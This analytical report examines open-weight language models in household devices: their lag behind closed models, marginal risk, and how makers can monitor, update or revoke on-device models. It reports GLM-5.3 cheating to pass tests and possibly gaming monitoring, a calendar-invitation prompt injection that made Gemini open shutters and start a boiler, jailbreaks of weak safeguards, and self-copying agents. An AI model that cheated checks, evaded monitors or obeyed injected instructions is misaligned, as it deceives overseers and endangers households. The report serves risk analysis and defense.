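These companies depend on developers continuing to publish their models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data to model how developers choose how open to make their models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be publishing mainly for long-term gains. A developer that stops expecting those gains may stop publishing. Luong cites reports from late 2025 that Meta planned to keep its next major model closed, partly because Chinese labs had used its open Llama models to catch up.

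### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could buy a few hundred products sold as AI appliances, disconnect them from the internet and see which functions still work. They could then take the products apart, measure the memory and look for weights files. Many Qwen models come under the Apache 2.0 license, so a product that contains one should include the license text in its menus or documentation. Researchers would need the company to disclose which model it uses if the model runs on a server.

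To measure whether open release brings AI into products sooner, researchers would need to record when each model became available and when products that used it reached customers. They would need to compare products that do the same job and run their models in the same place, since a chatbot on a server is much easier to launch than a vision model in an oven. They would also need to include products that companies abandoned because they had no affordable model. Open weights may matter most for these products, which launch dates alone would miss.

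Some models start as hosted services and become open later. If the hosted period lasted six months or more, researchers could compare how quickly new products appeared before and after companies could download the model. Kimi K3's hosted period was only eleven days, which is too short for this comparison.

Sales figures would be hard to interpret. Chinese shoppers told Xinhuanet in February 2025 that they hoped to use a government trade-in program to replace large appliances, so sales could have risen that year even if DeepSeek attracted no buyers. An analyst at the research firm Runtu told Yicai at the time that DeepSeek's effect on the appeal and sales of televisions was not yet clear. A better measure would be how many owners were still talking to their televisions three months after the update, but only the manufacturers and the companies that run the servers have those records.

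## How much harm could models on household hardware do?

Dangerous abilities such as skilled hacking usually appear first in closed models, then in very large open-weight models, and later in models small enough to run at home. People debating open release often treat these delays as one. Models that run on most phones and home hubs are much more than three months behind the frontier, but someone who hears that open models are three months behind might assume that these are too.

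### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are about three months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on an index of many tests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed Anthropic model released 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the strongest models in existence.

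Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can handle. Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, although some of the difference may come from outside companies hosting the open models badly.

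The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). So in October the lag was six to seven months, though some of the scores come from only a few tests.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The range, given in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through.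 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none of them had active defenders. In 2025, AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months from internal tests.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. In July, AISI couldn't say whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump within about five months.

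### How far home devices trail the frontier

At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need more than 200 times the 6 GB of memory that an app can use on a 12 GB iPhone. Phone owners therefore can't run a model this good on their phones until someone trains a far smaller one that matches it.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that run on a home computer take to match the best models of any kind. It calculated that an RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory that cost less than $2,500, could hold a model of up to about 40 billion weights at four bits each, with room for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models of that size and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured how many months apart the lines were. The smaller models lagged by 6.3 months on a combined index, a little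 over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

That estimate compares the models a gaming card could run with the best models overall, open or closed, so it already includes the lag between closed and open models. In October 2025 Epoch AI put that lag at around three months. Subtracting it leaves very roughly three to nine months between the best open models and the ones a gaming card could run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject that runs into the fall of 2026, has no newer estimate for home hardware.

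Few appliances contain anything like a gaming card. To estimate when smaller devices might catch up, one can use the "densing law", a trend that researchers at Tsinghua University proposed in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). It concerns a model's capability density:

density = weights a reference model would need for the same score ÷ weights the model has

A four-billion-weight model that does as well as an eight-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts that researchers estimated density for 29 open base models and found that the highest densities doubled about every 3.3 months. If that trend continued, the wait after Kimi K3's release for a model as good as K3 would be as follows.

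| Hardware | Largest model at 4 bits | Times smaller than K3 | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card, 32 GB | 40 billion weights | 70 | 6.1 | 20 months |
| Phone with 6 GB free | 12 billion weights | 233 | 7.9 | 26 months |
| Appliance with 2 GB free | 4 billion weights | 700 | 9.5 | 31 months |

The phone and appliance rows leave no memory for the conversation, so they slightly overstate what those devices can run. They also assume that K3 uses each weight as efficiently as the best small models do. If it doesn't, the wait is shorter.

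Recent small models have in fact caught up much faster than the table implies. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Willison (2026), one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and had come out in June. The densing law would have allowed about 16 months for a model 28 times smaller to get that close, and it took about two. (The index has since changed, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the same model 20, so the 52 is comparable only with other scores from that version.)

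The small model needs a lot of time to do this well. Artificial Analysis measured a 119-second wait before the first word of an answer, on a server that produces 64 tokens per second. That suggests about 7,600 tokens of reasoning. An iPhone running the 1-bit Bonsai writes 11 tokens per second, and at that speed the same amount of reasoning would take more than 11 minutes.

Tunguz puts the lag for phones at 23 months, about the time between the releases of GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model that matches GPT-4o and runs on a phone. This is one investor's comparison of two models, but it is probably a better guide to what a household product can do than the three-month figure.

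### Small models know fewer facts

A small model can match a large one's average score and still know much less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that two open models with about 30 billion weights matched GPT-5 on its overall index. One of them, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 55 on agent tasks, compared with 46 for a version of GPT-5. But on a test of factual knowledge that also measures how well a model avoids making things up, the two small models scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10.

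*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether this weakness is fading, using factual questions and 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. In simplified form, it fitted this equation:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of weights) + c × months since the start of 2024

Here b was 0.149, so a model with ten times the weights scored about 15 percentage points higher on the questions. If small models were improving at storing facts as fast as the densing law implies, c would be about 0.013, a gain of 15 points a year at any given size. The measured value was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model of a given size stores about as many facts as one did three years ago, although models have become better at reasoning for their size.

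Skills compress into small models better than obscure facts do, and this affects which dangers reach home hardware first. Writing code and planning an attack on a computer network depend heavily on skills, while making biological weapons also requires obscure facts. A small model's lack of those facts is only partial protection, since with an internet connection or a folder of scientific papers it can look up what it doesn't know.

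### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How much harm a model adds depends largely on what it is compared with. A model that explains how to culture bacteria may add a lot compared with a library, but nothing compared with an open model that people downloaded last year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to agree on.

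Once anyone can download a model, building it into an oven adds almost nothing to what a criminal could do with it, such as hacking. Installing it there can still create new dangers for the people in the kitchen.

Misuse becomes easier when a dangerous model shrinks enough to run on an ordinary computer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that the largest open models still mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. But running one on a rented server is already cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running a capable model on a home computer would save an attacker little money, but there would be no server company that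 might notice the misuse.

A phone would be a poor substitute. At the speeds PrismML measured for Bonsai, an iPhone would take ten days to read 100 million tokens and 105 days to write that many.

### OpenAI's worst-case test and later assessments

Before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm attackers could do with the model. Its researchers assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards, so they fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed models and with existing open models.

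*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a practical biology test. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models roughly matched gpt-oss on the test, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to biological risk, but it judged the addition small given those other open models and published the weights.

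This is a sound way to measure marginal risk on the day of release. It can't set a permanent upper limit on that risk, because attackers can later use better fine-tuning methods or connect the model to tools that didn't exist in 2025. The comparison is also less reassuring if DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't run a similar test before publishing their models, because OpenAI was then comparing its model with releases that nobody had shown to be safe.

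Governments and competitors have since tested several Chinese open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested alongside it. CAISI rated its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so an attacker who had access to one of those models would have gained little from GLM-5.2.

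Anthropic based its warning about GLM-5.3 on simulated tests, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit from the model too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and its test compares the model with hosted models that have safeguards. Someone who already had GLM-5.2 would gain less.

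Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 has clearer implications for household products. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model used public security fixes for the Firefox browser, which hadn't yet reached users, to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves within weeks, but a refrigerator or a camera may wait months for a fix or never get one. GLM-5.3 can make these devices less safe without running on them, because an attacker can use it to learn about a flaw from the published fix before the devices are updated.

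Supporters of open release reply that defenders can use the same models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (The Next Web) that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Appliances support Papadatos's view, since defenders may find a flaw in an old thermostat as quickly as attackers do, but usually only the manufacturer can fix it.

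### Heaters, locks, microphones and cameras

A model in a household product doesn't need much intelligence to cause harm if it controls something dangerous. The 1-bit Bonsai failed 39 percent of a tool-use test, which would be alarming in a model that controls a gas stove. The harm a mistake causes depends on the rest of the product. A wrong command to an oven could start a fire, but it only wastes a few minutes if conventional software limits the temperature and someone has to press a button before the oven heats up.

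Product makers can introduce such mistakes without meaning to. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on recipes, for example, would need to repeat its safety tests afterward.

Outsiders can also misuse a product's controls. In 2025, security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could get Google's Gemini to open a home's shutters and turn on its boiler. Keeping Gemini's weights secret didn't prevent the attack, but because Google hosts the model, it could add defenses on its own servers. With open weights, an attacker can practice on a private copy until the attack works, then use it on products that contain the same model.

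Mass production makes a shared flaw more serious. Suppose a company has sold a million electric heaters, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of turning on when it shouldn't. If the failures are independent, about 100 heaters turn on each day, and the number rarely goes below 70 or above 130. If a single trigger affects every heater, the long-run average can still be 100 a day, but all million turn on together about once every 27 years. An attacker who knew the trigger could turn them all on at a chosen time, and at 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

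Closed models have this problem too, since Apple installs the same models on a very large number of devices. Open models can spread a flaw across unconnected brands. Two rival heater companies, for example, might have fine-tuned the same Qwen model without knowing that the other had done so. The framework warns of failures that cascade when many applications depend on a few base models.

Criminals were hijacking home devices long before language models existed. In 2016, software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices with weak passwords, and an attack that used them left many Americans unable to reach sites such as Twitter. AI hardware gives hijackers more computing power to steal, but few serious attackers would want it for running large models, because rented servers are cheap and phones are slow. A hijacked device is more valuable for its connection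 to the home network, which lets an attacker reach other devices and make malicious traffic look like the household's.

A home device that runs a model may also have a microphone or a camera. UGREEN's home hubs let owners search their footage by description, and an intruder who controlled such a hub could use the same function to find out when the house is empty, without having to watch a month of video. Processing video at home still protects a family from leaks at the manufacturer, but it makes the device's security more important, whether or not the model's weights are open.

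### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

Some researchers worry that AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend and that people will be unable to stop them. The November 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai leaves out this risk, called loss of control, because the companies say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They give this as a reason for limiting the framework's scope, and they cite no study that looked for an effect and found none. Z.ai publishes some of the most capable open models, so it has an interest in the answer. The companies promise to add loss of control to the framework if evidence emerges.

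This position has some support so far, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was closed. If only the most capable models can get out of control, the first serious case will probably involve a closed model inside a lab, months before any open model has the same abilities. Open weights also help researchers study the problem. AISI says some of its own safety work requires access to weights.

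Amodei takes the opposite view, because nobody can withdraw open weights. If thousands of people had copies of a model that misbehaved, they would all have to notice the problem and agree to stop running the model. Open release would also make it easier for an agent to start copies of itself elsewhere, because it could download the weights instead of having to steal them, as an agent running on a closed model would.

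*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers in tests by the security company Irregular. Closed models break rules too, so this doesn't show that openness caused the behavior, but Z.ai can't remove it from copies that people already have. The framework lists "the ability to game post-deployment monitoring" among the flaws that could spread from a shared base model to many products. A model that deceives its monitors is a standard example of how people might lose control, so the framework includes part of the risk it says it leaves out.

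The lack of evidence therefore does little to support either position. Nobody has seen an open-weight model get out of control and resist attempts to stop it, and nobody can compare how often this happens with open and closed models. The case that open release adds to the risk rests on reasoning about how hard it is to recall a released model, and it is strongest for models capable enough to copy themselves and find servers to run on. A model as large as Kimi K3 can't run on a thermostat. A small model that runs a family's heating and door locks could still do damage, but the owner can unplug the device it runs on. If a household device were only an interface to an agent on a rented server, the agent would keep running after the owner unplugged the device.

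## Can a model be monitored, repaired or withdrawn once it is in a device?

An owner can stop a malfunctioning heater by unplugging it. To fix or stop a million heaters, a company has to reach them over a network, and the heaters have to accept its instructions. Whether that is possible depends mostly on how the product maker built them, and much less on whether the developer published the model's weights. Each of the five methods of post-release control fails for different reasons.

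### Monitoring and tracing

A company that hosts a model can see every request, but it doesn't always ask who is sending them. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, describes a March 2026 test by the consumer group PIRG, whose researchers signed up as developers with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. On each of three platforms, the researchers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear in less than 15 minutes.

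Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose makers claimed to use Gemini. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs automated checks on how developers use its models. Such checks may catch a toy after it has gone on sale, but a company could catch it earlier by asking developers about their products when they sign up.

The maker of an on-device model can look for problems without recording conversations by collecting counts, such as how often a filter blocked a reply or the owner pressed "stop". A sudden jump in these counts after an update would be a useful warning, but they can't reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to count.

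A developer of open weights has even less information. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests using indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, altered versions uploaded publicly, and incident reports shared between companies. It acknowledges that these signals don't fully make up for the missing information.

Developers can't see where their open-weight models are running, but a survey of the internet gives some idea. In January 2026, security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. Nearly half offered models that could call other software. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so somebody had changed the settings on these computers, perhaps without understanding the result.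 The models' developers had no way to close these computers to strangers.

The survey is a poor measure of how many people run local models. It covered most of a year, and one computer can appear under several internet addresses in that time. It also missed every machine behind a properly configured home router, where most appliances are.

Tracing methods try to identify a model, or text it has written, after the fact. In one common text watermark, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each token, then slightly favors one of the halves. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favored tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favored half. If 140 did, the result would be

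(140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

The software that picks a model's tokens can add a watermark to the output, but users who run the model themselves can turn this off, as Casper and colleagues note. Other marks are part of the weights. A developer can train a model to give an odd reply to a secret question, which works as a fingerprint, or add a faint pattern to the weights directly. Researchers can also compare two weights files to test whether one model descends from the other.

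The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. People can get around them with some effort, but they are still useful. The institute expects the main obstacle to be getting the websites that distribute models to adopt them.

For household products, a fingerprint is probably more useful than a text watermark. A developer that suspected a toymaker of using its model could buy the toy and ask it the secret question, though fine-tuning or the toy's own filters might suppress the reply. A match could support a complaint or lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop the toy from working.

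### Filters and safeguards in the weights

A toymaker can improve a filter for every toy at once if the filter runs on a server. If it runs inside the toy, it has to share memory with the model. A filter with one billion weights at four bits each takes 0.5 GB, which is a quarter of the spare memory in an appliance that has 2 GB free.

Users can switch off filters published with open weights, but the UK AI Security Institute still considers the filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Those are most of the risks a toymaker faces, since young children will not replace a toy's software.

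To hinder more determined users, researchers have tried building safeguards into the weights themselves. People can remove safeguards from open weights, so developers can only make removal harder. Most safety training comes late and teaches the model to withhold dangerous material it has already learned. Developers can also leave that material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

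O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers first searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. About 92 percent contained fewer than two such terms and were kept. The strictest filter removed the rest. A milder version used a small language model in the last part of training to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

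The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

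The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

In another test, more relevant to an appliance company, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. The safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still knew no more about dangerous biology than before. So fine-tuning a model on an oven maker's recipes can weaken ordinary safety training but is unlikely to undo the effect of filtering.

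The experiment was limited to models that were weak for their size, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. It tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but carrying out an attack takes much more than knowledge. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in a passage they were given, as it might in a product with web search. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of such passages, reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood every attack on the model.

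O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of training, and that someone able to do that much could do more. They think suitable training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, but this is uncertain because nobody knows how good the text has to be.

Filtering seems to suit precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Experiments that filtered out toxic text have had less success, perhaps because producing such text takes no special knowledge. Kumma's problems were more like toxicity. Many harmless documents mention where people keep matches, and a biology filter wouldn't remove a willingness to discuss sex with a child. Casper and colleagues add that filtering may be difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

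Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found the data filter they applied to gpt-oss ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to tell whether the method itself failed or was poorly carried out.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion weights, filtering was about ten times as hard to undo as a leading method for making a trained model "unlearn" something. As the models grew, all the defenses became weaker relative to the training budget, but filtering weakened more slowly. That makes it promising for large models, though a model with 1.8 billion weights is closer in size to one used in a toy than to a frontier model.

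### Sending a repair

OpenAI's 2025 repair of GPT-4o shows how fast a company can change a model on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that made the model flatter users reached all ChatGPT users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that accompany every request. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI moved users over gradually to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI finished the repair about four days after it finished the rollout.

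A product maker repairs an on-device model with an over-the-air update. The maker signs the update so that the device can tell it from a forgery. The maker's computer reduces the update to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the company. The device holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. It calculates the hash of the file it received, uses the public key to check the signature against that hash, and installs the file only if the signature is valid.

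A well-built device repeats the signature check every time it starts, so that nobody can swap in other software later. The check protects the model only if the maker includes the weights in the signed package, rather than signing the operating software and treating the model as an ordinary data file.

Many devices have two storage areas for software. An update goes into the idle one, and the device switches to it when the file is complete. If the new version fails to start, the device switches back. A model the size of the 1-bit Bonsai, which is 3.9 GB, therefore needs 7.8 GB of storage. A maker that fine-tuned its model with LoRA can sometimes avoid the large download by replacing only the weights that LoRA added.

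Careful makers send updates in stages. Suppose a company updates 1 percent of its million heaters, and the update has a flaw that turns each heater on by mistake about once every 10,000 days. The 10,000 updated heaters produce about one failure a day, so the chance of at least one failure within three days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. Updating all the heaters at once would have caused about 300 failures in that time. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without staging it, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

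A staged rollout works only if the company notices the failure. OpenAI had tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users first, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the users. A toymaker that judged an update by how long children kept talking to the toy could make the same mistake.

An attacker could also use the update system to install an old version of the software, which still has a genuine signature, and bring back a flaw that the maker has fixed. To prevent this, the device keeps a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, often by permanently blowing tiny fuses in the chip, and will not install anything older. This protection complicates a rollback like OpenAI's, because the maker would have to sign the old weights again under a new version number. That is easy for a company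 that still has its key and its engineers.

Devices also have to be online to receive an update. If each one has a 30 percent chance per day of connecting and installing it, 30 percent have it after a day, 92 percent after a week and 99 percent after two weeks. These figures hold only if every device eventually connects. If 5 percent never do, 50,000 of the million heaters keep the flawed model for as long as they work.

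A repair to an open-weight model may have to pass through several organizations. If Alibaba corrected a flaw in Qwen3.6 27B, PrismML would have to compress the new version, and hipfire would have to convert PrismML's files again. A product maker would then have to test the result and send it to its devices. A maker with capable engineers could shorten the wait by correcting the weights itself, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

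### Revoking access to a model that is already in the home

A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer by rejecting the customer's requests. To do the same with an on-device model, a company has to prevent the device from running a file it already has. The methods resemble those that stop a rented film from playing after two days.

The maker encrypts the weights before installing them. The key sits in secure hardware, a part of the chip that the device's ordinary software can't read. Before the device can use the key, it has to prove to the maker's server that it hasn't been tampered with, a procedure called remote attestation. The server sends the device a random number. The secure hardware signs that number together with a hash of the software the device has loaded, and the server compares the hash with that of the approved version. The random number prevents an altered device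 from reusing an old answer.

If the answer is right, the server issues a license that expires after a set period, such as 30 days. The device renews the license whenever it is online. To revoke access, the company refuses to renew it.

The length of the license determines how long revocation can take. If 30-day licenses expire on dates spread evenly over the month, the average device keeps its model for 15 days after renewals stop, and the last one keeps it for 30. Daily licenses would make revocation faster, but a heater in a mountain cabin would lose its model whenever the internet was down for a day. A sensible maker would let the heater fall back on an ordinary thermostat. The maker would also have to decide in advance what happens if the company closes, because nobody would then be issuing licenses.

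Someone with physical access to a device can attack its secure hardware. In 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin interfered with the power supply of the processor in a Tesla's entertainment system and unlocked features that Tesla charges for. The weakness was in the chip, so Tesla couldn't remove it with a software update. A company whose secrets are worth millions has to expect this kind of attack, even though few families will try it on a refrigerator.

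The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai describes encrypting a model's weights and managing the keys on the graphics processor as promising but not demonstrated for frontier models. Casper and colleagues think the specialized hardware may cost too much for smaller developers. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data while it stays encrypted. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Apple's AFM 3 Core has three billion.

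A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few of its layers on a server. Switching off the server would then disable every copy. But the device would have to contact the server for each token, which is slow, and it could no longer work offline. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld portions of the small models studied so far.

None of this helps a developer that has already published the complete file, though a product maker can still use all of it in its own products.

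### What happened to Kumma, and what could happen to gpt-oss

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report on the company's talking bear. The suspension cut off GPT-4o, which had produced the sexual conversations, but OpenAI had no control over another model the bear used, from the French company Mistral. Landymore reports that the bear was using the Mistral model when it gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches.

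FoloToy made the more effective repair. It said it had strengthened its filters and deployed new safety rules from its own servers, and in December PIRG found that its bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. It isn't clear whether FoloToy acted because of the bad publicity or because it had lost its supplier.

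In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that the advertising may have been false, or that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it was using an open-weight model, the suspension had pushed the toymaker from a model that OpenAI could monitor to one that it couldn't.

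OpenAI has not had to withdraw gpt-oss, but a withdrawal could miss many copies already downloaded. The model is downloaded three million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. If OpenAI took four days to notice a flaw and withdraw the model, as it did with the GPT-4o update, about 400,000 copies would be downloaded in the meantime. Many downloads are automated or repeated, so fewer than 400,000 people would have downloaded it in that time. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a developer can also make a model obsolete sooner by publishing a safer replacement. Most companies that want the best available model would switch, but few people who prefer the flaw would.

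If Kumma had run an open-weight model inside the bear, the model's developer could have complained to FoloToy or sued over the license, but it couldn't have suspended anything. FoloToy could still have paused sales. To correct the bears it had already sold, it would have needed an over-the-air update, and each bear would have behaved as before until it next went online. Because the real Kumma used a server, FoloToy's new rules applied the next time a child spoke to it.

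If FoloToy had sold the bears without any way to update them, the only remedy would have been a recall, and toy recalls miss some toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), PIRG's original report on Kumma, describes how PIRG bought recalled toys that were still being sold illegally.

| Case | Who could act | How far the action reached | What it couldn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
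| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Every ChatGPT user within about four days | Advice people had already followed |
| Kumma with hosted models | OpenAI and FoloToy | FoloToy's account; then every connected bear | For OpenAI, the bear's other models |
| Kumma with local open weights (hypothetical) | FoloToy | Bears that go online and accept updates | Bears that stay offline |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI and download sites | New downloads | Copies people already have |

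If the bear had run its model locally, therefore, OpenAI could not have intervened as it did, and the more important means of control would have worked more slowly. The loss of control would still have been smaller than "can't be recalled" suggests, provided that FoloToy had built in updates and wanted to send them. The hosted bear was safer mainly because a second company had a reason and a means to intervene. However, it also sent children's conversations to a server, which a local bear would not have had to do.

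### Products that nobody updates

Many makers of connected products don't tell customers how long they will provide software updates. In November 2024, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that they had checked 184 such products, from hearing aids to door locks, and that the web pages for nearly 89 percent didn't give this information. Without it, a buyer can't tell a product that will get updates for two years from one that will get them for ten, though a missing date doesn't prove that updates will stop early.

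Even a stated support period can be shorter than the life of the product. Samsung's promise of up to seven years of updates compares well with most, but a refrigerator that lasts 10 to 15 years could go without guaranteed updates for its last three to eight. In October 2025, Google ended support for its Nest thermostats from 2011 and 2012. They still controlled the heating, but owners could no longer operate them from the app, and they stopped receiving security fixes.

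A thermostat that follows a schedule can work quite well after its updates end. A language model that takes instructions from emails or calendar invitations is more exposed, because people keep finding new ways to manipulate such models. Connecting it to fewer things would help. For example, a maker could design the last update to disconnect the model from door locks but still let it provide recipes.

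If a device is locked to software signed by its maker, nobody else can repair it once the maker ends support, not even an owner who has found the corrected weights online. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, faced this problem when it announced in December 2024 that it was closing. The robot cost about $800 and depended on the company's servers. Before it closed, Embodied released an update that let owners connect the robot to a server they ran themselves. A company that goes bankrupt more suddenly may not release such an update in time.

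### Open weights in a locked product, closed weights in the wild

A manufacturer can control the model in its device even when the model's weights are public. A game console can block unapproved copies of a game that anyone can buy, and a toy can likewise block any model that its maker hasn't signed. Suppose a toymaker installs Llama 3.2 3B in a bear locked this way. Anyone can download the same weights, but nobody can put an altered version into the bear without defeating its protections. The toymaker can also filter the bear's replies, update the model, let its license expire and switch it off.

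To keep control of a model in a device, the device's maker needs to have paid for a chip with secure hardware, protected its signing key and kept the update servers running. The maker of a cheap toy may have done none of these things, and would then have little control over the model, whether it is open or closed.

The weights of a closed model can leak once a company ships them to the public. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues studied Android apps that used machine-learning models and found that 41 percent didn't protect the models at all. They could extract the models from 66 percent of the apps that did, using fairly simple methods. The models were small and most of the apps had little worth stealing, so the developers may not have tried very hard to protect them.

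Larger companies have also shipped closed models with light protection. Chrome stores Google's Gemini Nano as a file on the user's computer, and in 2024 people copied the file from a test version of the browser and posted it online. Phones usually protect their files better than a desktop browser does.

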